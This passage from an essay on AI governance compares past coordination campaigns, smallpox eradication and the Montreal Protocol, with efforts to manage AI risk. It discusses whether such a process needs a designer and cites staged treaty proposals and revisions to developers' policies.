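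More detail mainly makes a plan more likely to work if adopted. It may not make adoption much more likely, and could make it less likely by showing countries exactly what they would have to give up. Governments could also start with the weaker plan and strengthen it later, unless they decided it had already solved the problem.

### Whether a process needs a designer

Past campaigns succeeded without anyone designing the final version in advance. WHO's first vaccination target for smallpox and the first limits in the Montreal Protocol were both precise, but the target was wrong and the limits were too weak. Both campaigns could have answered most of the five questions at the start and still failed if they had kept to their original plans.

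These efforts recovered because the people involved could see that the plan was not working and had the authority to change it. They agreed on the goal and could count smallpox patients or measure gases in the air. They also had years to learn, and their mistakes in that time led to deaths but did not make success impossible.

A process for AI has less of each. MIRI wants to stop frontier development and Amodei wants to slow it, so even people who fear the same catastrophe disagree about the goal. METR and Anthropic have struggled to tell whether models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic can change its own policy quickly, but no other developer has to follow. It revised the third version four times in under five months. The draft treaty would let the United States and China change its limits for everyone if both agreed.

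One commenter on Critch's essay asked whether a forum comment would count as a pivotal act if it eventually led people to solve alignment. Historians might trace a success back to something that small, but nobody could have relied on it beforehand. Many uncoordinated efforts could likewise end the acute risk period without anyone planning it, but people couldn't tell whether those efforts would be enough until the period had ended.

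A designer would not have to foresee every step. Scher and colleagues' staged version of the treaty begins with modest measures, such as confidential reports between governments, and adds stronger ones as political will grows. An automatic trigger for each stage would make the treaty's progress depend less on the political mood at the time.
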